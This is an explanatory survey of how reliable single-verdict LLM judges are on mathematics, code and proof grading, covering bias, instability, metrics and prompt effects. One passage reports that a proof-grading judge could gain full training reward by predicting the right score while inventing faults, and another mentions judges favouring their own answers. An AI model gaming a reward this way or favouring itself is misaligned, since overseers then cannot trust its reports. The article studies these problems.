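# How reliable are single-verdict LLM judges on mathematics, code and legal analysis?

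## What does an LLM judge do when it gives a single overall verdict?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to assess answers, usually ones written by other language models. It takes in a question with one or more answers and writes a verdict, such as a mark out of ten, "correct" or "incorrect", or the letter of the better answer. The method became common after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's preferences with those of people. People use it mostly because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic scores, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, work badly on open-ended text.

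LLM judges now have three uses. The first is ranking models in benchmarks. *CodeHOI* (2026), which tests how well models write code for scenes of hands handling objects, has a judge compare the results of every pair of models on each task and converts the wins into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The second is choosing among candidate answers. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) have a model write eight solutions to one problem, and judges select one through a knockout tournament of seven matches. The third is training, where the judge's score serves as the reward and the model shifts towards whatever scores well. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof-writing model this way in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, with a judge that gives each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

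A bad judge does the most lasting damage when it is used in training, because the model being trained learns the judge's mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small model under five judges, and changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in the trained models' scores.

### What the prompt contains

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write the prompt as P = (I, Q, R): an instruction, a question and the response to judge. For a comparison it becomes P = (I, Q, R₁, R₂). The first form is pointwise judging and the second is pairwise judging. Here is an invented pointwise prompt for a small coding problem:

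```
Grade the solution to the programming problem below.
Consider correctness, clarity and efficiency.
Explain your view briefly, then end with one line:
"Score:" and a whole number from 1 to 10.
```

Problem: Write a Python function second_largest(xs) that
returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of
integers, or None if there are fewer than two distinct values.

Solution:
def second_largest(xs):
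    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

And a pairwise prompt for the same problem:

```
Read the problem and the two solutions below. Decide which
solution is better overall. Ignore their order and length.
End with one line: "Better: A" or "Better: B".
```

Problem: (as above)

Solution A:
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]

Solution B:
def second_largest(xs):
    values = sorted(set(xs))
    return values[-2] if len(values) > 1 else None
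```

Solution A is wrong. Given the list 5, 5, 3, it returns 5 when the problem asks for 3, and it crashes on a list with one element. Solution B handles both cases. A pointwise judge has to notice the flaw without another solution to compare against. A pairwise judge can compare the two, but its verdict is less informative because one of two wrong programs can still win. The two forms can also disagree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey of the field, *LLMs-as-Judges*, that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when it sees them side by side.

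Both prompts ask for holistic judging: one pass that ends in a single overall score or preference. The pointwise prompt does name three criteria, but the model weighs them in its own way and only the total comes out. A 6 might mean elegant code that fails or clumsy code that works. Decomposed judging scores each criterion first and then combines the scores by a stated rule. The usual rule, which Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out for training rewards, is a weighted sum:

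*overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K*

where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k its weight. Suppose correctness has weight 0.7, clarity 0.2 and efficiency 0.1, and solution A gets 2, 9 and 9. The total is 1.4 + 1.8 + 0.9 = 4.1, and anyone can see that correctness dragged it down. Anyone can also see that neat layout has bought a broken program two points, which may be a reason to choose another rule, such as failing every incorrect answer outright. Guan and Du use a vote: several judges each compare two candidates on one aspect, and the candidate with more votes advances.

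A judge that explains its verdict in writing is still judging holistically if it doesn't score each criterion separately. The judge that Shao and colleagues trained first lists the faults it finds in a proof and then gives one score for the whole: 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound overall but it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap. Shao and colleagues saw that such a judge could earn full reward in training by predicting the right score while inventing the faults, so they trained a second model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score.

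The prompt may also include a reference solution, a known correct answer, though none exists for an open research problem. If solution B is given as the reference, the judge can check a program against one that works instead of working out what correct code would do. This is easier in principle, but a correct answer that takes a different approach can look wrong because it differs from the reference.

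### Bias and instability

A judge can be biased or unstable, and the two problems need different remedies. Bias means that its errors lean one way, such as towards the first answer, the longer answer, answers it wrote itself, or passing everything. Instability means that its verdicts differ when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when someone runs the same prompt twice. Close calls can vary between runs because language models normally generate text with some randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) makes the same distinction and notes that a majority vote over repeated runs reduces random variation, while correcting for bias does not. Voting does not remove bias, because every run shares it.

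A judge can be perfectly stable and still wrong. For example, a judge that always answers "A" is consistent but ignores what it is judging. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, agreed with itself the most across repeated runs, scoring 0.992 out of 1. The same model had the worst position bias, with the share of its verdicts that went to the first answer 19 percentage points away from an even split. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small judges and found that the one that gave identical scores on 97.3% of items agreed less well with human ratings than the one that did so on 92.3%.

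Swapping the order of two answers can reveal that a judge is biased towards the first position or that its verdicts are unstable, but a single swap cannot tell the two apart. Repeated runs can show whether the judge consistently favors the first answer or changes its verdict from run to run regardless of order.

A judge can also be stable without exercising any judgment, by being insensitive to every change. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves quality unchanged and to change it when a small edit alters quality. Deleting *set* from solution B is an edit of the second kind, because it removes only a few characters but breaks the program on repeated values. Judges that did well on the first requirement, scoring 0.945, scored only 0.319 on the second.

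### Where the ground truth comes from

Showing that a verdict is wrong requires a label to check it against. For code, the label usually comes from unit tests, small programs that run the answer on chosen inputs and compare the output with the correct output. These tests are objective and repeatable, but they catch only the errors that their inputs expose. In the problem above, solution A would pass a test suite that had no lists with repeated values and no very short lists. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, as necessary but insufficient, because correct code must pass them but wrong code may pass too.

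Passing the tests isn't always necessary for code to be correct, either. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the problems in that benchmark, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. The audited problems were chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject working code, which is at least about 16% of the whole benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that a later review found roughly 30% of the tasks in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, to be flawed.

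Tests are more reliable on self-contained contest problems. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 repaired programs that passed the tests but differed from the known solution, and found 4 of them (1.85%) wrong. It cites a higher rate, 6.5% of a sample of 101, for programs written from scratch on the same kind of problem. Errors of this size matter once judges are accurate. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a flawless judge scores only 95%, because its correct verdicts count as errors when they contradict a wrong label, such as when it passes working code that the tests reject.

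When a mathematics problem has a known final answer, checking that answer is easy and nearly free of error, but it doesn't check the reasoning. Shao and colleagues stress that a model can reach the right number through flawed logic or lucky mistakes. For proofs, the label has to come from mathematicians who read and grade them. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses olympiad proofs that experts graded from 0 to 7. For most of these proofs, it counts only a 7 as correct, but it also reports results with both 6 and 7 counted as correct. A proof with one small gap is correct only under the second rule, so a judge's accuracy depends on which rule is used.

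Some labels that appear to be ground truth come partly from LLM judges. In the last two training rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2, an automated procedure built from the model's own verdicts replaced human graders. Its developers found that the labels agreed well with experts, but accuracy against such labels still partly measures how much one judge agrees with another.

Of the three fields, law has the least reliable labels. Multiple-choice exam questions have an answer key, but a legal memorandum or an essay on a set of facts does not, and it can't be tested by running it, as code can. The label is the mark that lawyers or law teachers give, often using a marking scheme. Two competent graders can agree on the law and still differ over how many marks to deduct for a missed counterargument. Their level of agreement with each other therefore limits how much a judge's agreement with them can show,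 so a careful study reports both. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) did this for student essays, which are similarly difficult to grade. It compared each judge's error with the typical gap between two trained human raters, and the best judge's error was smaller than that gap on only one of four essay sets.

### The measures

For pairwise judging, the fair procedure shows each pair twice, once in each order. Two figures follow from it:

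*averaged accuracy = correct verdicts ÷ (2 × number of pairs)*

*order-consistent accuracy = pairs judged correctly in both orders ÷ number of pairs*

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses the second. The gap between the two can be wide. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer:

| Outcome | Pairs | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 60 | 120 |
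| Right only when the correct answer comes first | 25 | 25 |
| Right only when the correct answer comes second | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong in both orders | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 150 |

Averaged accuracy is 150 ÷ 200 = 75%. Order-consistent accuracy is 60 ÷ 100 = 60%. On 30 pairs the judge chose the same position in both orders, picking the first answer on 25 and the second on 5. Noise alone would have split those pairs about evenly, so the result suggests a bias towards the first answer.

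Judges that ignore the content of the answers also score differently on the two measures. One that picks at random gets 50% on averaged accuracy and 25% on order-consistent accuracy, while one that always answers "A" gets 50% and 0%. Showing each pair in both orders exposes the second judge's bias. The need for this became clear in an early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for sensitivity to prompt wording, where the correct answer always came first. Most judges got a perfect score on that version, but the score reflected only the layout.

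Self-consistency measures instability:

*self-consistency = items with the same verdict on every run ÷ number of items*

Naik and colleagues use three runs. The unanimity rate has to be reported with the number of runs, because each added run makes unanimity less likely. A judge that departs from its usual verdict on one run in ten, independently each time, is unanimous 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time with two runs and 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% of the time with three.

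Pointwise pass-or-fail judging has two kinds of error. False acceptance is passing a wrong answer and false rejection is failing a correct one:

*false acceptance rate = wrong answers passed ÷ all wrong answers*

*false rejection rate = correct answers failed ÷ all correct answers*

The plain names avoid a real muddle. When a judge accepts a flawed proof, Shao and colleagues call it a false positive and Naik and colleagues a false negative. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight:

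*balanced accuracy = 1 − (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate) ÷ 2*

Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. If 70 of 100 proofs are flawed and a judge fails all 100, its plain accuracy is 70%. But it judges all the flawed proofs correctly and none of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50%, the same as a coin toss.

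Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a further reason to prefer this measure when the purpose is to compare models. If a model's true pass rate is x, the judge will report

*(1 − false rejection rate) × x + false acceptance rate × (1 − x)*

If a judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones, two models with true pass rates of 50% and 60% will appear to have pass rates of 60% and 66%. Both models look better than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from ten points to six. The shrinkage factor, here 0.6, is always twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus one. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models, which would not hold if it favored its own answers.

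Cohen's kappa takes a different approach and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

*κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)*

Here p_o is the share of items on which the judge and the labels agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given each one's overall rates of passes and fails. The judge that fails all 100 proofs agrees with the labels on 70, so p_o = 0.70. The agreement expected by chance is also 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.70, so kappa is 0.

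Collot and colleagues criticize kappa because it changes with the proportion of correct answers in a dataset. A judge that passes 90% of correct answers and fails 80% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 85% on any dataset. Its kappa, however, is 0.70 when half the answers are correct and about 0.25 when only one in twenty is, so kappas from datasets with different mixes are little help in deciding which judge is better. Collot and colleagues also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. This objection is stronger for code with sound tests and problems with known answers than for law, where the label is itself one reader's opinion and agreement between readers is the thing to measure.

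## Are judges less reliable on mathematics and code than on other tasks?

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on which judge it is and on how hard the two answers are to tell apart. In the main benchmark with objective labels, most judges did better on mathematics than on general knowledge. The evidence is mixed on whether verdicts change more easily on mathematics and code than on other subjects. Holistic judges are often said to be especially unreliable on logic-heavy work, and part of that reputation probably comes from mistakes in mathematics and code being easier to prove.

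### Where the claim comes from

The claim that judges are less reliable on mathematics and code goes back to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote to compare chatbots. The questions are split evenly among eight categories: writing, roleplay, reasoning, mathematics, coding, extracting information from text, science and the humanities. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with these people on 85% of first-turn votes, while the people agreed with each other on 81%.

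Zheng and colleagues also tested the judges for three biases. For position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality, and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. For verbosity bias, they took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each list with reworded copies of its own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 8.7% of the time. For self-preference, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself, but Zheng and colleagues judged the data too limited to show whether the bias exists.

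As a judge, GPT-4 has misjudged answers to math questions that it can solve itself. One question asks for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. The two chatbots being judged answered $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 and declared the second chatbot right. It answered 280 when asked the question by itself, so the wrong answer in the prompt had misled it.

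Zheng and colleagues then counted such failures on ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 cases. The count fell to 6 when GPT-4 was told to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it was shown a reference answer. GPT-4 had written the reference answer itself, so it could be wrong, but it had done so without seeing the chatbots' answers. This helped because a judge that solves the problem with the candidates' answers in view can copy their mistakes. Judging a question about how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, GPT-4 copied one chatbot's faulty working and got 20, although it had found the correct number, 19, when it solved the problem alone.

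This shows that a judge can misgrade mathematics problems it is able to solve. It doesn't show that judges are less reliable on mathematics than on other subjects, because Zheng and colleagues didn't make a comparable count of false acceptances in any other subject. GPT-4 might have accepted just as many tempting wrong answers about history. The count also covers only ten questions, one judge from 2023 and answers from two weak chatbots.

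People also cite *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) for the claim, but that paper contains no mathematics or code. Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT rate news summaries for qualities such as coherence and fluency, and conversational replies for qualities such as naturalness and engagingness. They found that its ratings matched human ratings better when the prompt required it to explain them. For the coherence of summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.344 when ChatGPT gave only a number and 0.635 when it wrote an analysis first. Chiang and Lee warn that they tested only two tasks and can't guarantee that the results carry over to others.

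### Accuracy by subject

A fair comparison needs objective labels in every subject. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) took questions from existing datasets with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers came from the same model, so their style was much the same, and their average lengths were almost equal (562 and 561 tokens, the word pieces that models read). A judge therefore had little except correctness to distinguish them.

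The benchmark has 350 pairs. Of these, 154 are knowledge pairs drawn from college-level exam questions, 11 for each of 14 disciplines, including law. Another 98 are logic puzzles and similar reasoning problems, 56 come from mathematics competitions and 42 come from programming contests.

Each judge sees every pair in both orders. It gets credit if it picks the correct answer twice, or once with a tie in the other order. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o, at 56.6% overall, as only slightly better than random guessing, which they put at 50%. But a judge that picks at random in each order would score only 25% on this measure. A 50% baseline fits a judge that picks an answer at random and keeps it when the order changes.

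The table gives percentage scores for some of the models tested. All used the same prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.8 | 54.1 | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.4 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 26.2 |
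| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |

LLM judges don't appear to be less reliable on mathematics. Tan and colleagues tested 15 set-ups, counting o3-mini's three effort levels separately, and 14 scored higher on mathematics than on knowledge. The exception, Claude 3 Haiku, scored about one point lower on mathematics. The pattern also held for GPT-4o with the simplest form of holistic judging, a prompt that asked only for the better answer. It scored 66.1% on mathematics and 61.9% on coding, against 44.2% on knowledge.

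Coding gives the claim more support. Of the nine set-ups without a reasoning model, six did worse on coding than on knowledge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse. Coding was also the only category in which all four models tested as both solvers and judges solved the problems more often than they picked the correct solution. However, all six set-ups with a reasoning model did better on coding than on knowledge, which makes it hard to attribute the other set-ups' weakness to coding itself.

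These comparisons are rough. With 42 coding pairs, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so chance could explain why GPT-4o scored nine points higher on coding than on knowledge. Its 24-point advantage on mathematics is too large to be chance. The knowledge questions also include some mathematics and physics, so the categories don't cleanly separate logic from other skills.

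The categories differ in difficulty as well as subject, which is a more basic problem for the comparison. Each comes from a different dataset, and its pairs depend on where GPT-4o made mistakes. Scores can also depend heavily on which model wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Difficulty can matter more than subject even within mathematics and code. RewardBench, an older benchmark, also contains correct and flawed mathematics and programs. Tan and colleagues note that the strongest model gets up to 97% on those, though they suspect that training data included some of the material. On their own coding pairs, none of the five reward models they tested (models trained to output a score) got above 55%.

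Newer judges are much more accurate. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on the same 350 pairs in spring 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct answer 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%. The researchers took one verdict per pair and turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. GPT-4o, for example, scored 66.7% under their procedure.

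The effect of the scoring rule can be estimated. A pair on which the verdict flips counts as half a success in averaged accuracy and as none in order-consistent accuracy. So, ignoring ties:

*order-consistent accuracy = averaged accuracy − (flip rate ÷ 2)*

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. Norman and colleagues report 67.6% accuracy and a 38.0% flip rate for GPT-4o-mini. Subtracting half the flip rate from the accuracy gives an estimated order-consistent accuracy of 48.6%. Tan and colleagues measured 50.0% for the same model under the stricter rule, so the formula works well here. In the worst case for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where every error came from a flip, its order-consistent accuracy would be 92.8%, assuming it does equally well in the order that wasn't scored. That is still well above the 80.9% overall that o3-mini achieved at its highest effort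 level.

Norman and colleagues don't break these scores down by subject, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy of 96.4% means it made only about 13 errors. Even if all 13 were among the 98 mathematics and coding pairs, it would have judged about 87% of those pairs correctly. On problems of this difficulty, the best judges of 2026 are not especially unreliable at mathematics and code.

Small judges differ in which tasks they judge poorly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports how closely two small models' ratings correlated with human ratings on each task. In mathematics, LLaMA-3-8B's ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.026), while Qwen2.5-7B's correlation was 0.506. Both models did best on factual knowledge (0.592 and 0.678) and poorly on writing (0.156 and 0.132). LLaMA's results therefore fit the common claim that judges are less reliable on mathematics than on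 other tasks, but Qwen was much better at judging mathematics than writing.

### Stability by subject

In an appendix on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues report that 86% of verdicts in both mathematics and coding stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped, compared with 76% in reasoning, 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. In the humanities, 60% of verdicts went to whichever answer came first. If logic-heavy work made judges unstable, we would expect swaps to change more verdicts in mathematics and coding, not fewer.

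Zheng and colleagues add that judges were more confident about mathematics and code even though they were often wrong, as in the bookstore example. A judge that has wrongly arrived at 295 will probably pick that answer wherever it appears.

Norman and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They ran 16 judges in both orders on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, which has far more logic-heavy material. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Average agreement between repeated runs also fell, but only from 0.943 to 0.911.

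The most likely explanation is how close the two answers are in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped 98.8% of the time for GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but only 67.5% of the time for the more evenly matched GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. On MT-Bench's mathematics questions, often only one chatbot gets the right number, while two travel blog posts may be about equally good. JudgeBench deliberately makes its pairs hard to tell apart by taking both answers from the same model. Results from the two strongest judges support this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, presumably because they could tell which answer was correct.

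Yagubyan measured how often two inexpensive OpenAI judges changed their verdicts in different task categories, and the pattern differed between the judges. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 39% on coding and 11% on reasoning, while GPT-4.1-mini's was 22% on coding and 32% on reasoning. Both had flip rates below 5% on knowledge and roleplay. These results are some evidence that verdicts are less stable on logic-heavy tasks, but each category had few questions, and the differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge.

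Instability and inaccuracy can also have different causes. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish judgment error, where the judge gets quality wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, from judgment bias, where something irrelevant sways it. A judge makes an error if it accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it misses the mistake, but shows bias if it rejects 7 until someone adds a confident "undoubtedly". Zhou and colleagues test for bias by changing an irrelevant feature, such as tone or order, without changing the quality of the answers. They measure it only on items that the judge first got right, because otherwise a judge that is bad at mathematics could look biased.

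### Why mistakes in mathematics and code are easier to prove

You can show that GPT-4 was wrong about the books by adding three numbers. If it had preferred the duller of two travel posts, the only evidence against it would be that people disagreed, and people disagree with each other too. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People called its judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. A large share of the apparent judge errors in a preference benchmark may therefore be differences of taste or mistakes by the human voters.

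It is hard to say whether judges are better at open-ended tasks, because scores on MT-Bench and JudgeBench aren't directly comparable. In tests by Norman and colleagues, seven of the 21 judges matched the labels more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and the other 14 less often. But the best score on MT-Bench was 85%, and no judge can get much higher when the people who labelled it agree with each other only about four times in five. A score of 85% on MT-Bench may therefore be close to perfect, while a judge that scores 85% on JudgeBench has demonstrably misjudged about 50 of 350 answers.

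Judges that agree with human preferences at similar rates can also differ widely in accuracy on tasks with objective labels. All 21 judges matched between 79% and 85% of the human votes on MT-Bench, but their accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench by Cohen's kappa but twentieth on JudgeBench, so its agreement with people about chatbot answers would have been a poor reason to choose it to grade mathematics or code. Inferring agreement with people from benchmark accuracy is risky too, since *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that scores on established judge benchmarks carried over only weakly to developers' preferences in interactive coding.

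## How much does the verdict change with the prompt, the scale or a second run?

An LLM judge's accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the model. On mathematical proofs, a stricter prompt can lower a leading model's accuracy by more than the gap between that model and a much smaller one. Reordering a rubric or relabelling its scores changes between about a sixth and a half of individual scores, though it often has little effect on how well they track human scores. Running the same prompt again usually changes less, and averaging over runs removes most of that variation but can't correct a prompt that sets the wrong standard.

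### Six judges and three prompts on olympiad proofs

The most direct evidence on mathematics comes from Naik and colleagues, who asked whether checking a proof requires a leading model. They tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at low and high reasoning effort, and four smaller open models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B (20B means 20 billion parameters). The models judged AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems from three expert-graded sets, IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench, without a reference solution or a problem-specific marking scheme.

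Each judge evaluated each proof three times with each of three prompts, all of which require an explanation and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The IMOBench prompt gives little guidance beyond the instruction to check whether the solution is logically sound and reaches the right answer. The ProofBench7pt prompt sets out a seven-point marking system. The GIMO prompt tells the judge to act as a meticulous olympiad examiner and check every step.

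Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. Self-consistency varied more, with the small models trailing the leading ones by up to about 25 points. Even the most consistent small model, Qwen3.5-122B, was about 7.6 points behind the least consistent leading model. The small models were therefore only somewhat less accurate than the leading ones, but much more likely to give a different verdict on a second run. Their extra errors were mostly false acceptances. Their false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average than the leading models', while their false rejection rate was only 1.1 points higher.

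The prompt affected every model's results, and the GIMO prompt did the most harm. With it, GPT-5.2 at high effort lost 27.3 points of balanced accuracy, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so unless GPT-5.2 also accepted more incorrect proofs, it must have rejected at least 54 more of every 100 correct proofs.

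### Why the strict prompt rejects correct proofs

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) prints the GIMO prompt, under which a solution is correct "only if every step is rigorously justified". The judge must report every issue, classify it as a critical error or a justification gap, and not fill any gaps itself. A proof with gaps fails even if its conclusion is true. A judge told to find every issue will nearly always find one in a long proof. Olympiad markers are more forgiving and can give full marks to a proof that leaves a routine step to the reader.

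Naik and colleagues suggest another cause. A judge that goes step by step may object to something that the proof's overall structure resolves. That probably contributes, but results from Mahdavi and colleagues suggest the standard for passing matters more. They compared GIMO with two other prompts. The General Summary prompt also has the judge review each step in order, but has it check only whether the step is valid. The OPC prompt instructs the judge to pass any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7 and to forgive a list of small slips.

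The table shows approximate error rates for a majority vote over five runs on 429 expert-graded proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues report the share of accepted proofs that are correct and the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts. The error rates are calculated from these two shares and the overall accuracy, which together imply that about 22% of the proofs are correct.

| Judge | Prompt | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
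|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | General Summary | 9% | 33% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OPC | 8% | 21% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GIMO | 0.4% | 74% | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B | General Summary | 48% | 13% | 69% |
| Qwen3-30B | OPC | 40% | 9% | 76% |
| Qwen3-30B | GIMO | 5% | 44% | 75% |

GPT-OSS-120B rejects about three quarters of the correct proofs with the GIMO prompt, but only a third with General Summary, which also goes step by step. Qwen3-30B is much more lenient and passes 40% or more of the flawed proofs with the two prompts other than GIMO. GIMO prevents so many of these errors that its balanced accuracy with this model is about level with OPC's. GIMO's strict wording is therefore a poor choice for GPT-OSS-120B but a reasonable one for Qwen3-30B, and a prompt that worked well with one model needs testing again when that model is replaced.

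Requiring every step to pass can reject many correct proofs even when the judge rarely errs on a single step. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, independently each time. A correct proof with 20 steps then passes only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. When Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge each step separately and reject the proof if any step failed, the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 78.5% to 36.4%.

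Training can make a judge less sensitive to the prompt. After Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched the expert label, the OPC and GIMO prompts gave similar results. But the training hardly helped on hard problems with known final answers. On these problems, the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose from 60.4% to 62.6% with the OPC prompt, which is within the normal variation between runs. The researchers concluded that the judge had mainly learned how strict to be when passing a solution, and had not become much better at checking mathematics.

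### How judges come to accept flawed proofs

Naik and colleagues also read the explanations that judges gave when they accepted flawed proofs, and found two common failures. In the first, the judge repeats the flawed argument and approves it. One proof combined inequalities invalidly, and GPT-OSS-120B restated the step as if it were valid. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it copied a chatbot's wrong total for the books.

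In the second failure, the judge repairs the proof without saying so. When another proof left out part of a case analysis, GPT-OSS-120B made up the missing justification and passed the proof, although the task was to judge what the proof contained. Both failures occurred with all the models, including the leading ones.

A low false acceptance rate doesn't show that a judge has avoided these failures, because a judge that rejected nearly every proof without reading it would also have a low rate. The GIMO prompt brought the rate close to zero for most models. To find out whether judges could locate the errors, Naik and colleagues took 140 flawed and 60 correct proofs from IMO-GradingBench. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each flawed proof using a correct proof and the marking scheme, and the researchers checked 15 of its descriptions. They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, revise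 a set of prompts until, for each flawed proof, at least one prompt led GPT-OSS-120B to the right error.

The search ended with 12 prompts that together exposed nearly all of the 140 errors. No single prompt came close. The strictest, which tells the judge to assume that the proof is wrong, found 108. Another counters the judge's habit of silently repairing proofs by asking it to say what changes the proof needs and to fail the proof if it needs any. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently recognize most of these errors when a prompt directs it to the right kind of check. However, the count depends on one model that wrote the error descriptions and another that decided whether the judge's complaint matched them.

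These prompts make poor judges on their own, because some reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Failing every proof rejected under any of the 12 prompts would reject even more correct proofs.

### Twelve calls and a threshold of eight

A second search looked for a set of prompts and a voting rule with high balanced accuracy. The resulting ensemble makes 12 calls to the same model. Five of them use one general grading prompt. The other seven use a different prompt each:

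- find the first invalid step
- look hard for a serious flaw, but ignore trivial gaps
- compare what the proof establishes with what the problem asks
- list every claim and decide whether any doubtful one is fatal
- check that each theorem's conditions hold
- apply a different level of strictness to each branch of mathematics
- check number theory and combinatorics proofs for missing cases

The ensemble makes five general and seven specialized calls, and accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 accept it. A proof accepted by all five general calls therefore still needs three of the specialized ones, and a proof rejected by all five fails even if every specialized call accepts it.

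The ensemble outperformed the best single prompt for each of the four open models, although the search had used only GPT-OSS-120B. On ProofBench, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above that of the leading models, and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Naik and colleagues report maximum gains of 9.1 points in balanced accuracy and 15.9 points in self-consistency, although the ProofBench figures imply a 9.7-point gain in balanced accuracy. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones, while GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted about 5% of flawed proofs.

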